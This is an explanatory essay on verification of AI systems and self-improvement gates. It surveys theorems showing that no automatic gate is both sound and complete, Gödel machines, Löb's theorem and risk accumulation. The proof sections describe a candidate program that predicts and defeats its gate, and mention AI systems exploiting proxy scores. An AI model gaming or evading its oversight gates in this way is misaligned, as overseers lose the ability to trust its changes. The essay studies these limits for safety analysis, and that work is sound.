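# Whether AI Systems Must Be Verifiably Correct to Be Deployed and to Improve Themselves

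## What verification is and the three claims at issue

In engineering, verification means establishing that a system does what it is supposed to do. Makers of aircraft controls, medical devices and computer chips do much of this before release, using some mix of mathematical proof, testing and statistics. Large AI systems such as language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, came into wide use without anything like a proof that they behave correctly, and AI companies now use them to help build the next generation. People disagree about whether this matters and why, partly because they mean different things by "verified", so it helps to start with a program simple enough that everyone agrees what it should do.

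### Checking a sorting program

Checking that a program is correct requires a specification, an exact statement of what the program must and must not do. For a program that sorts a list, the specification only has to require that the output is in order and that it contains the same items as the input, each the same number of times. The second requirement is easy to forget, but without it a program that always returned an empty list would pass, because an empty list is in order.

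Testing means running the program on some lists and checking the results. Each run checks only one list, and twenty different items can arrive in about 2.4 billion billion orders. A computer trying a billion of them every second would need about 77 years. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) made the same kind of calculation for a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2^54 possible pairs would have taken more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. He proposed reasoning from the mechanism's internal structure instead of treating it as a sealed box.

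Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification on every input the specification covers. It works from the program's text, without running it. Attempting such a proof can expose bugs, as it did in TimSort, the default sorting routine in Python, Android and much of Java. In 2013 a group that included Stijn de Gouw and Frank de Boer tried to prove the Java version correct and failed because the program had a bug.

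*Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections* (de Gouw, de Boer and colleagues, 2017) explains the bug. TimSort divides the list into stretches that are already in order, called runs, records their lengths, and merges them. Each run in the record is supposed to be longer than the next two together. Counting back from the newest run, lengths that obey this rule grow so fast that 40 entries are enough for any list Java can hold, so the program reserves space for 40. But after a merge, it checked the rule only among the newest entries. Suppose the lengths are 120, 80, 25, 20 and 30. Since 25 is less than 20 plus 30, the program merges the 25 and the 20, which leaves 120, 80, 45 and 30. The last three obey the rule, so the program stops checking, although 120 is now less than 80 plus 45. If this happens often enough, the record fills with runs that are too short. On a specially built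 list of 67,108,864 items, the record needs a 41st entry and the program crashes. Java's maintainers had responded to an earlier crash report by enlarging the space for mid-sized lists, and had listed the bug as fixed.

The group then repaired the program by having it check one run further back, and verified the repaired version. De Gouw and de Boer put the proof at more than two million inference steps, thousands of them manual. It establishes that the program always finishes without crashing, but not that the output is in order or holds the same items as the input. A person can still truthfully call the program formally verified, because a proof covers only the properties in its specification, and this one did not include correct sorting.

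To make a statistical estimate, the tester draws lists at random from those the program will receive in use, counts the failures, and works out how high the true failure rate could plausibly be. The result extends to lists nobody has tried, but it is a percentage rather than the certainty a proof would give. For TimSort the estimate would have been near zero, and correct, because hardly anyone sorts a list designed to break the program. It would not have protected against someone who built such a list on purpose.

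The estimate also depends on the mix of inputs. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures measures 94% accuracy, while a colleague with the proportions reversed measures 86%. In Germany, which has roughly four cats to every three dogs, accuracy in real use would be 90.7%. Both testers counted correctly, but their test sets didn't match the operating conditions, meaning the situations a system encounters in use and how often each occurs.

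### Why a language model resists the same treatment

A programmer can trace the fault in TimSort to a line of code, but cannot do the same for a language model's errors. The model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers. Training adjusts them step by step until the model's output fits a vast body of text and, later, ratings of its answers by people or programs. Nobody chooses the numbers individually, and nobody can read off what each one does. Wiesbrock writes that when a classifier mistakes a cat for a dog, there is no place in the code to repair, and more such errors are bound to come. A tester therefore learns little from a single failure and has to measure how often the system fails.

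The missing specification is a separate difficulty, and probably the deeper one. Anyone could write down what a neural network trained to sort numbers must do, even though the network would be as opaque as any other. Nobody can do this for a general language model, because people ask it to do things like summarise a contract or console a friend, and no exact statement covers what a good answer is in every such case. Much narrower systems have the same problem. A car that brakes for pedestrians would need a definition of "pedestrian" in terms of camera pixels, which nobody has. Even for ordinary software, the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, considers writing exact requirements as hard as writing programs. He observes that loose requirements usually do no harm because the programmers who read them apply common sense.

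Some parts of a model's job can be specified exactly. Developers can specify that a model with access to a computer must never write outside one folder, or that a program it has written must sort its input, and then try to prove that the model or program meets the requirement. Such a proof would not show whether the model's advice was good.

### Gates and proxy scores

A gate is any procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed change to a system, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a human reviewer. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies automated gates, which must always stop and return an answer, and defines two desirable properties for them. A gate is sound if it never accepts a bad change and complete if it never rejects a good one. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything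 is complete, but achieving both is difficult.

"Bad" can be defined by either of two scores. Moser and colleagues distinguish a system's true score, which may be impossible to compute, from its proxy score, which a gate measures instead. For the sorting program, the true score might be whether it sorts every list, and the proxy score how many of 1,000 test lists it sorts. A program that stored the answers to those 1,000 lists and returned wrong answers for all others would get a perfect proxy score. A gate that is sound by the proxy score can therefore still be unsound by the true score, which is the one its owners care about.

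For language models, the proxy is often another model's rating. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) reserves "verifier" for evaluators with a soundness guarantee and calls learned evaluators "judges". Everyday usage is looser, and people often conflate the two when arguing about "verified" improvement.

### Recursive self-improvement

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic account of machines improving machines in 1965. In a passage reprinted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, he defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention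 people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Many quotations omit this proviso, but Gizmodo includes it. Good doesn't say there how anyone, including the machine, would tell that a new design was better than the old one.

In current use, recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves AI systems, including itself, and each gain helps produce the next. Wen (2026) points out in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that repeated optimization without this last condition is not enough. For example, a program that spends a month making a sorting routine faster is only optimizing, however many rounds it takes. If the program itself spends much of its time sorting and switches to the faster routine as it goes, the process is recursive, but only weakly, and it will soon run out of gains.

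AI self-improvement does not require a single machine to rewrite its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) describes a loop that runs through a whole research operation, including AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing hardware. It also says that a growing share of AI labour in such an operation does not by itself demonstrate a sustained loop.

Chen and colleagues distinguish self-improvement arrangements by who validates an improvement. In some, a person reviews each change. In nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed, an automatic signal scores the changes while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements with no human review. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement"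 for the far end of this range, where an AI system designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. By the company's count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it was merging in May 2026, but Anthropic still placed itself short of that point because people chose the goals. While people direct the work, somebody can overrule a gate that has let a bad change through, whereas a closed loop has nobody to do so.

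### Three claims

A person who holds that AI "must be verified" may mean any of the following:

- (a) An unverified system cannot work reliably enough to use.
- (b) A system cannot keep improving unless its improvements can be verified.
- (c) Nobody should deploy an unverified system or let it improve itself.

Meyer defends (a) for professional software, where he thinks a program is useful only if it is correct or very nearly so. He borrows an argument about size from Dijkstra. If a system has 1,000 components and each independently has a 99.9% chance of being correct, the whole system has only a 37% chance of being correct. He does not extend the claim to translation or image analysis, where a tool is worth having once it makes mistakes less often than the alternative. Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue in *Hallucination Stations* that beyond a certain level of task complexity, language models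 can neither do the work nor check that it is right.

The computer scientist Rich Sutton gave an early version of (b) in *Self Verification, The Key to AI*, arguing that an AI system can't build up knowledge, or keep it correct, beyond what it is able to check without people's help. A recent version appears in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), which reports an experiment where the performance of a system trained on its own output barely changed, while loops with an independent verifier reached at least 99% accuracy. Catalini, in *Where Self-Improving AI is the Beginning of Infinity*, expects the self-improvement loop to stop in fields where nobody can automate the checking. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubts that progress on automatically checkable tasks carries over to the other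 abilities a system would need to improve itself. Most of these writers use "verified" to mean confirmed by some reliable signal of success, rather than proved. This is a much weaker requirement, which makes (b) more plausible.

The strictest advocates of (c) are Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who want mathematical proof of safety. Others ask for less, or for something different. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-author of Anthropic's essay, says tools are needed to verify that the work of AI systems is correct and matches human intentions. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* treats the matter as one of degree, asking which configurations call for stronger safeguards. In Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), a physics professor calls full autonomy "the worst idea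 in the history of humanity." The professor objects to removing people from the process, so better verification might not change the professor's mind.

Claims (a) and (b) are factual, so experiments or records of use can provide evidence against them. Claim (c) is a norm, and someone can hold it even if (a) and (b) are both false. For example, a person may accept that an unverified system works 999 times in 1,000 and still refuse to let it fly a passenger aircraft. If (b) is true, a self-improving system that nobody can check will stall early, and banning it would prevent less. Defenders of (c) most want a rule if (b) is false, because the system may then keep gaining ability while nobody can tell what else about it has changed.

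## Theorems on what an automatic check can decide

The proof about TimSort covered a single program and took thousands of manual steps. An automated gate in a self-improvement loop has to check whatever program comes next, without a person's help. Results from the 1930s and 1950s imply that no such gate can be right about every program. Several recent papers apply these results to AI, with conclusions ranging from a warning about test suites to the claim that a general AI can never be certified as safe.

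### Rice's theorem

A program halts on an input if it eventually finishes instead of running forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program halts. Henry Gordon Rice extended this result in the early 1950s by proving that no program can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial property of what they compute. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice's theorem does not cover facts about a program's text, such as its length, which are often easy to check.

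To prove this, suppose a checker could decide, for any program, whether it sorts lists correctly. Take any program A and any input, and write a new program that first runs A on that input, ignores the result, and then sorts its list with a routine known to work. The new program sorts correctly exactly when A halts, because otherwise it never reaches the sorting step. The checker's answer for the new program would therefore determine whether A halts, which Turing proved no program can do in every case. With "delete all files" in place of the sorting step, the same argument rules out a perfect detector of programs that delete files.

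### A candidate that defeats its gate

In their paper on self-improvement, Moser and colleagues treat an AI agent, including its trained parameters and the code around them, as a program p, and a proposed update as another program q. A gate V(p,q) decides whether to make the update. It always halts, and outputs 1 to replace p with q or 0 to keep p. Let J(p) be the true score of p. A gate is sound if it outputs 1 only when J(q) is greater than J(p), and complete if it outputs 1 whenever J(q) is greater than J(p). They prove in Theorem 1 that no gate can be both sound and complete.

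For the proof they choose a very simple true score. J(p) is 1 if p, run on the input 0, halts and outputs 1. Otherwise J(p) is 0. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose V is a sound and complete gate, and let the current agent p be a program that just outputs 0. Then J(p) = 0.
2. Write a candidate q that runs the gate on itself, computing V(p,q). If the gate accepts, q outputs 0. If the gate rejects, q outputs 1. To do this q needs access to its own text, and a classical result, Kleene's recursion theorem, guarantees that such programs exist.
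3. Suppose the gate accepts q. Then q outputs 0, so J(q) = 0 and q is no better than p. The gate has accepted a bad change, so it isn't sound.
4. Suppose the gate rejects q. Then q outputs 1, so J(q) = 1 and q is better than p. The gate has rejected a good change, so it isn't complete.

The gate must either accept or reject the candidate, and either decision is wrong, so no gate is both sound and complete. The proof requires only that the score depend solely on what a program computes and that some program score higher than another. For example, a gate for sorting programs would be wrong about a candidate that sorts every list if rejected and returns an empty list if accepted.

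Moser and colleagues call Theorem 1 close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. For a fixed p, "better than p" is a non-trivial property of what q computes, so Rice's theorem rules out a perfect gate. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that defeats the gate by predicting its decision, an extreme version of what real AI systems do when they exploit their scoring. They formalised this theorem and the next two in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to dispute how well the definitions fit real AI systems.

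### Search, randomness and secrecy

A developer may not need to judge every candidate correctly. It would be enough to have a procedure that finds one improvement whenever the list of proposals contains one. Theorem 2 rules this out too, even if the procedure can read the code of the program that generates the proposals. The generator in the proof lists a candidate q first, followed only by copies of the current agent. When run, q computes which candidate the procedure will pick from this list, then outputs 0 if the pick is q and 1 otherwise. If the procedure picks q, q is a failure. Otherwise q is an improvement, and the procedure has missed it by returning nothing or a copy of the current agent. Rice's theorem alone does not cover this case, because it concerns classifying programs and not finding a single good one.

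Proposition 1 extends Theorem 1 to gates that flip coins. No such gate can always halt, accept each real improvement with probability at least 2/3, and accept anything else with probability at most 1/3. If one existed, it would halt however the coins fell, so it could only use finitely many sequences of flips. An ordinary program could run through them all, compute the exact probability of acceptance, and accept whenever it is at least 1/2. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which is impossible by Theorem 1.

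A developer could also keep the gate's code secret. A proposer then can't build the fatal candidate on purpose, but the candidate still exists, so the guarantee still fails. Moser and colleagues add that secrecy becomes less effective over time, because each acceptance or rejection reveals something about the gate. Their theorems do not cover a gate that includes human review, since a person isn't a program that always halts. Human review might therefore do better, but the theorems don't show that it does.

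### What a time limit restores

The impossibility depends on letting programs run without a time limit. Suppose instead that a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps, and that the gate checks a fixed number of proposals and limits the time for generating each. Then the gate can run everything and return the first candidate that scores higher than the current agent. By Theorem 3, this procedure always halts, returns only candidates that raise the time-limited score, and returns one whenever a proposal within the limits would raise it. The self-referential trick fails because the procedure runs candidates for up to T steps each, so it takes longer than T steps overall. A candidate that tried to run the whole procedure inside itself would hit the time limit and score 0.

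Automated research pipelines have time limits and finite lists of proposals, so Theorem 3 describes them better than Theorem 1 does. But its guarantee covers only the bounded score, which is a proxy for the true score, and Proposition 2 shows how far the two can differ. For example, an agent might solve all ten of its tasks, but too slowly for the time limit, so its true score is 10 and its bounded score is 0. In each round, the new agent solves one of the slow tasks instantly and stops solving another. After five rounds, it solves five tasks instantly and fails the other five, so both scores are 5. A gate that is sound and complete for the bounded score accepts all five changes because each raises that score, even though each lowers the true score.

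No candidate in this example refers to the gate or tries to fool it. Moser and colleagues recommend occasional retesting with a longer time limit, which would expose the loss. They leave open how quickly such losses could build up if the proposer adapts to the retesting schedule. The example also assumes that speed has no value in itself. Someone who needs instant answers might well prefer the last agent to the first, and in that case the true score should have included speed.

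### All programs and particular programs

A question about infinitely many programs is undecidable if no single procedure answers it correctly for all of them. People can still answer it for particular programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. CSER was replying to Alfonseca and colleagues, who had used Rice's reasoning to argue that nobody can guarantee the safety of a superintelligent AI. Their argument assumes that a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs as part of its own operation. CSER replied that engineers could build one that doesn't, but conceded that a complex program can be predictable in principle and still surprise everyone in practice.

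A separate problem is that some true statements about particular programs can't be proved in a given formal system. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. A program that searches all the proofs in such a system and stops if it finds a contradiction will therefore run forever, but the system can't prove that it will. Few people need to deploy such a program, though, and a stronger system may be able to prove what the first one can't. Rice's theorem gives no reason to think that a program designed with a proof in mind will lack one.

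For a language model, the main obstacle to an automatic check is the number of possible inputs rather than undecidability. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, point out that an ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation on each input, so it always halts. If inputs have a maximum length, a computer could in principle try them all. But there are 2^304 possible prompts of just 38 characters, at eight bits each, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. An agent that runs the model in a loop until the model's output signals that the task is done is not guaranteed to halt unless the number of steps is capped.

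Melo and colleagues want developers to build AI systems out of parts with proven properties, so that the properties hold by design. One of their designs requires no analysis of the network. A separate program checks each output, and a safe default replaces any output that fails. The combined system therefore passes the check on every input, whatever the network does. It may be useless if it returns the default most of the time. Somebody also has to write the checker, which requires a specification that is missing for most of what people ask of language models.

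Another option under Theorem 1 is a gate that gives up completeness and accepts an update only when a proof checker confirms a proof that the update is an improvement. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a 2003 design for a self-rewriting program, works this way. Moser and colleagues show that any such gate misses infinitely many real improvements, because a program can list every update that has a proof by working through all possible proofs, but no program can list every actual improvement. The gate can still have infinitely many improvements left to accept, just as someone who counts only the even numbers skips infinitely many numbers but never runs out. The theorem doesn't establish how large the accepted improvements are or how long it takes to find them.

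These theorems therefore give little support to claim (b), that a system cannot keep improving unless its improvements can be verified. A gate that accepts one bad change for every thousand good ones is unsound, but a system that uses it could still improve steadily if the bad changes are small or reversible. Moser and colleagues state that their results do not imply that self-improvement is impossible. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches the same conclusion after considering Rice's theorem and Löb's theorem, a related limit on systems that reason about their own proofs.

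### Stronger conclusions and their assumptions

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that, under strict definitions, no AI system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at the same time. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume it is safe. It is generally intelligent (an AGI) if it has some chance of solving each problem instance for which a human has a provably correct solution.

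In the simplest version of the proof, the task is to tell whether a program always halts. For any AI system A, the proof constructs a program G that runs A on G's own text. If A answers that G always halts, G enters an endless loop. Otherwise G stops at once. A safe system can't answer "always halts", because G would then loop forever and the answer would be false. So G does stop, and anyone who assumes that A is safe can prove this in a few lines. That person has solved an instance that A cannot solve, so A is not an AGI.

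The proof is correct, but the result depends mainly on the definition of AGI, which disqualifies A for a single failure on a program written to make it fail. A person would fail the same test. Suppose a program runs forever if Anna declares that it halts, and stops otherwise. Colleagues who assume that Anna is never wrong can prove that it stops, but Anna can't declare this without being wrong. This doesn't show that Anna reasons worse than her colleagues, because they can safely use a premise, her infallibility, that she can't. Panigrahy and Sharan write that they aren't arguing that human reasoning is superior, and that a safe, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting instances.

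The published version of Panigrahy and Sharan's paper, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, uses more modest terms, replacing "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning". It also extends the result from halting to other properties of behaviour, such as whether a program ever enters a harmful state.

Their result about time limits matters more in practice. For any limit T, they construct a program with a short proof that it does not halt within T steps, but an accurate system given slightly fewer than T steps has to answer "don't know" about it. The procedure in Theorem 3 avoids this problem because it runs for longer than any candidate it checks, but a developer who gives the gate less computing time than the agent can still run into it.

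Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, defines AGI by performance over a stated distribution of tasks and applies Rice's theorem to that definition. Majumdar concludes that recursive self-improvement is "ill-posed" if it relies on a system certifying its own general intelligence, or its successor's. This assumes that certifying requires a procedure that answers yes or no correctly for every possible agent. A system needs much less than this if it waits for a proof about one particular successor or tests its successor on a sample of tasks. Majumdar accepts that agents may keep improving on the tasks they can observe.

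*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) reaches the most sweeping conclusion, that no engineering progress will produce an AI that is both truly general and lastingly certified as safe. Gumbau Mezquita accepts Melo and colleagues' point that an algorithm can in principle check any single fixed, finite system. But a self-modifying system may turn into another system, and Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide which statements hold in all finite structures. The paper therefore treats self-modification as a rule that turns each program into a successor. If the rule turns even one safe program into an unsafe one, and some technical conditions hold, no algorithm can tell for every program whether its safety status will stay the same after the next step. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a certificate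 can last only if the system stops changing what it computes.

The theorem is sound, since it is Rice's theorem applied to a new property, but this last conclusion doesn't follow from it. Suppose a program counts as safe if it answers every question with a number and never answers 13, and suppose each self-modification adds one to every answer. A program that always answers 12 is safe now and unsafe after the next step, so the theorem applies. But a program that always answers 14 has successors that answer 15, 16, 17 and so on. Its answers change in every round, yet it is provably safe forever. The paper wrongly infers that no changing program can be certified from the fact that no algorithm works for all programs, which is the mistake the Pythagoras analogy illustrates.

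Two other assumptions make the conclusion look stronger than it is. Gumbau Mezquita defines "general" as capable of unrestricted self-modification. An AI that could rewrite everything except a filter on its own file access would not count as general, however capable it was, and the paper lists restricting the permitted changes as a way to avoid the problem, though this would somewhat limit self-improvement. The paper also assumes that any checker which finishes in finite time can examine only finitely many of a system's behaviours, so the system can misbehave in ways the checker did not examine. This is true of testing but not of proofs that work from a program's text, such as the one that covered every list TimSort could receive.

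Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor able to check a general AI must itself be a general AI, which then needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. The proof assumes that each supervisor also rewrites itself, so it would not apply if a developer froze the supervisor. The developer would still face the original problem of checking one complicated, fixed system. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that it is an empirical question whether a particular system ever becomes unsafe without its checker noticing, and that no general theorem can answer it in advance.

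## Self-improving systems that must prove each change

The Gödel machine doesn't need a checker that works for every program, because it only has to prove something about each rewrite it makes. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) allows it to change any part of its own code once it has proved that the change raises its expected utility, a measure of its expected performance over the rest of its run.

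### Inside a Gödel machine

The machine starts out running two programs side by side. One deals with the outside world in some ordinary, improvable way, and the other searches for proofs. The designers give the proof searcher a set of axioms, statements it may use without proving them. The axioms cover:

- how the hardware's memory changes from one step to the next
- what each computation costs, and which inputs count as reward or punishment
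- how the environment may respond, either exactly or as a range of probabilities
- the rules of arithmetic and probability
- the full text of the machine's starting program, including the proof searcher
- the utility function, for example the expected sum of all future rewards

The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. Only three instructions can add a line to a proof. One copies in an axiom, another applies a rule of inference, and the third records something the machine has just read from its own memory, so a proof can't contain an invalid step.

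The proof searcher looks for a theorem of one form, which is that at a stated moment in the near future, expected utility will be higher if a certain bit in memory is 1 than if it is 0. Setting the bit to 1 hands control to a proposed new program. Once the machine has such a proof, it checks that the stated moment hasn't passed and sets the bit. The new program may replace everything, including the proof searcher. It may even replace the utility function, if the replacement scores higher under the old one.

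Schmidhuber proves that any such switch is "globally optimal". Suppose the searcher finds a rewrite that would double the machine's speed, but making it would rule out another rewrite, a day's search away, that would make the machine ten times faster. Leaving the bit at 0 continues the search, so the utility of waiting already includes the better rewrite. If that rewrite is worth a day's delay, the theorem about the first one is false, and a machine with true axioms can't prove it. This optimality is weaker than the name suggests, because it compares the new program only with what this searcher, with these axioms and this much computing power, would have gone on to find.

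The guarantee also depends on the axioms being true. Schmidhuber assumes only that they are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false. If the axioms for a delivery robot overstate the range of its battery, the robot may correctly prove from them that a longer route is better, and then run out of power on the way.

### Why nobody has built a practical one

Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove useful with the time and memory it has. In practice this would exclude nearly every improvement. The search takes at most a constant factor longer than the fastest proof-writing program, but the constant is one divided by that program's starting probability, which halves with every extra bit of length. If a 100-bit program (about thirteen characters of text) could write the required proof in one second, the search might take about 2^100 seconds, or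 40,000 billion billion years. The machine could in principle rewrite its searcher to be faster, but it would first have to find a proof that the rewrite is useful.

Describing the world is probably even harder. To prove that one version of a chatbot will earn more reward than another, the machine needs axioms about how people respond to what it writes. Schmidhuber answers that probability axioms can represent uncertainty and that researchers often prove things about random environments, but those proofs are mostly about simple environments that somebody has fully specified. His own examples of easy proofs involve such environments, including one where the best strategy is to press a lever forever. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) cites a broader criticism by Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter, that logical reasoning is far less efficient than probabilistic methods for systems that interact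 with the real world.

Most later systems keep the name "Gödel machine" but don't prove their changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, tests them instead. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) finds that practical self-improving systems now rely on statistical estimates or benchmark scores. Schmidhuber co-authored one such approximation, *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues), which uses coding agents that edit their own code. It reports that an agent's benchmark score may not match its potential for further self-improvement, which a Gödel machine's proof would have had to consider.

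### Löb's theorem

Even with unlimited computing power, a machine that acts only on proof has trouble building a successor like itself, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Let S be a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic. Löb's theorem is that, for any sentence A, S can prove "if S proves A, then A is true" only if S can prove A.

The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

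1. Suppose S proves "if S proves A, then A", but does not prove A.
2. Add "A is false" to S as a new axiom, and call the result T. T is consistent, because if the new axiom led to a contradiction, S could have proved A by that route.
3. T proves that S does not prove A. If S did, A would be true, and T has an axiom that A is false.
4. The reasoning in step 2 is simple enough for T to carry out. So T can go from "S does not prove A" to "T is consistent".
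5. T has now proved its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem forbids. The supposition in step 1 was therefore wrong, and S does prove A.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) explains what Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff concluded from this in 2013. Suppose a machine M may take an action only after proving in S that the action is safe. M builds an assistant that uses the same proof rules, and the assistant reports that it has proved the action is safe. M can then conclude that S proves the action is safe, but not that the action is safe, because Löb's theorem blocks that step. M has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it can already conclude that the check will succeed.

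This is a nuisance with an assistant but a much worse problem with a successor. To approve a successor in advance, M has to show that whatever the successor later proves safe will be safe, including actions M has never considered, which amounts to proving that M's own rules are sound. M could instead work out every decision the successor will make, but then it would have little reason to build a cleverer one. M lacks what *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls "Vingean reflection", the ability to trust a later self without predicting exactly what it will do.

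The Gödel machine seems to have the same problem. Schmidhuber writes that later rewrites can't be destructive, because the proof that justifies the first one also covers all the rewrites it leads to. In one of his examples, a rewrite doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. Finding proofs sooner is useful only if the rewrites they justify are improvements, and it is hard to see how the machine could prove this in general without assuming that what it proves is true.

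### Ways round the obstacle

One solution is for each successor to use a weaker system. Let S0 be ordinary arithmetic, let S1 be S0 plus the assumption that everything S0 proves is true, and so on up to S100. A machine that uses S100 can trust a successor that uses S99, which can trust one that uses S98. Few practical questions depend on the theorems lost at each step, but after a hundred generations the machine uses S0 and can't approve another successor. This is acceptable when the number of generations has a known limit, as it might on a mission of fixed length, but not for open-ended self-improvement.

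Another limit is on the length of proofs. For any particular sentence A, S can prove "if A has a proof of at most a million lines, then A is true". If such a proof exists, S can use it to prove A. If not, S can confirm this by checking every proof up to that length. The obvious way to establish this trust therefore requires either the proof itself or an enormous search, which is the work that trust was supposed to save.

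Designers could also change what permits a machine to act. Weaver considers letting it act on a proof that A is provable, as well as on a proof of A. This deals with the assistant's report, but the machine might instead prove "either A is true or A is provable" without being able to tell which. It should act in either case, but neither permission covers this proof. Weaver's own proposal adds a notion of "assertible", meaning roughly that a sentence has a perfect justification. The enlarged system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible, but it gives up the general step from "A is assertible" to A and the rule that a statement about assertibility must be either true or false. The designers then have to program the machine to act on assertible sentences. Weaver proves that the system never shows a false sentence of arithmetic to be assertible, provided the axioms it started from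 are true, which the designers believe but the machine can't prove.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the problem to combining three standard assumptions about provability or belief with sentences that refer to themselves. One of the assumptions is that whatever is provable is provably provable. Several common logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when self-referential sentences are added. The paper constructs two logics that avoid this, and any logic that does so must give up part of the combination.

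An agent that simply assumes its later self will do well can also fail, as *Embedded Agency* describes in the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point, and today's version leaves it to tomorrow's, which it trusts. Each later version does the same, so the button is never pressed.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) drops the requirement of certainty, building on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. It studies when an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to modify itself. In the first result, the agent chooses in advance what it will do in every possible situation. If the agent is rewarded only for its behaviour, and not for how it is built, it gains nothing by modifying itself, because some plan without self-modification produces the same behaviour. But this leaves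 the agent nothing to work out later. The second result covers an agent that decides one step at a time, and assumes that its separate decisions will fit together well. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable", and present their results as sketches.

People who run a self-improvement loop have a simpler option. They can keep the proof rules and the proof checker fixed, outside the part that the system may rewrite. The system then never has to prove those rules sound, because its owners have decided to rely on them, as mathematicians rely on arithmetic without a proof of its consistency. The system can't improve the checker, but a proof checker can be a small program that rarely needs improvement.

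### How risk adds up over a million changes

A system that accepts changes on merely probable grounds will sometimes accept a bad one. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, tries to calculate how much progress it can make before the total risk becomes too large. At step n, the system proposes a change to its own parameters and a gate accepts or rejects it. The false acceptance rate δ_n is the chance that the gate accepts if the change is unsafe. The true acceptance rate TPR_n is the chance that it accepts if the change is safe. Scrivens sets two conditions for a gate that runs forever:

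- The sum of all the δ_n is finite, so total risk is bounded.
- The sum of all the TPR_n is infinite, so the system never stops accepting good changes.

If the false acceptance rate stays at one in a thousand, the first sum is infinite, and the gate will almost certainly accept an unsafe change eventually if unsafe changes keep being proposed. If the rate falls as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the sum is about 0.64, and the chance that the gate never accepts an unsafe change is one half, even if every proposal is unsafe. The second condition rules out a gate that is safe only because it rejects everything.

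The two rates are linked because safe and unsafe changes can look alike. Suppose a gate sees one score for each change, and no score is more than ten times as common among safe changes as among unsafe ones. Then whatever scores the gate accepts, TPR_n is at most 10 times δ_n, so a tiny false acceptance rate forces a tiny true acceptance rate. Scrivens uses a standard inequality to cover cases where the ratio has no upper limit but is rarely large:

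TPR_n ≤ C · δ_n^β

Here C and β are constants that depend on how much the two kinds of change overlap, and β lies between 0 and 1. If β is 2/3 and δ_n falls like 1/n², then TPR_n falls at least as fast as 1/n^(4/3). The sum of TPR_n over all n is then finite, so the second condition fails. The argument works whenever δ_n falls at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p greater than 1.

The argument doesn't work for every schedule. If δ_n is 1/(n ln² n), total risk is still finite, but Scrivens concedes that the best possible gate may then meet both conditions. The general claim that gates based on overlapping scores can't allow endless safe improvement is therefore false unless it restricts how risk falls.

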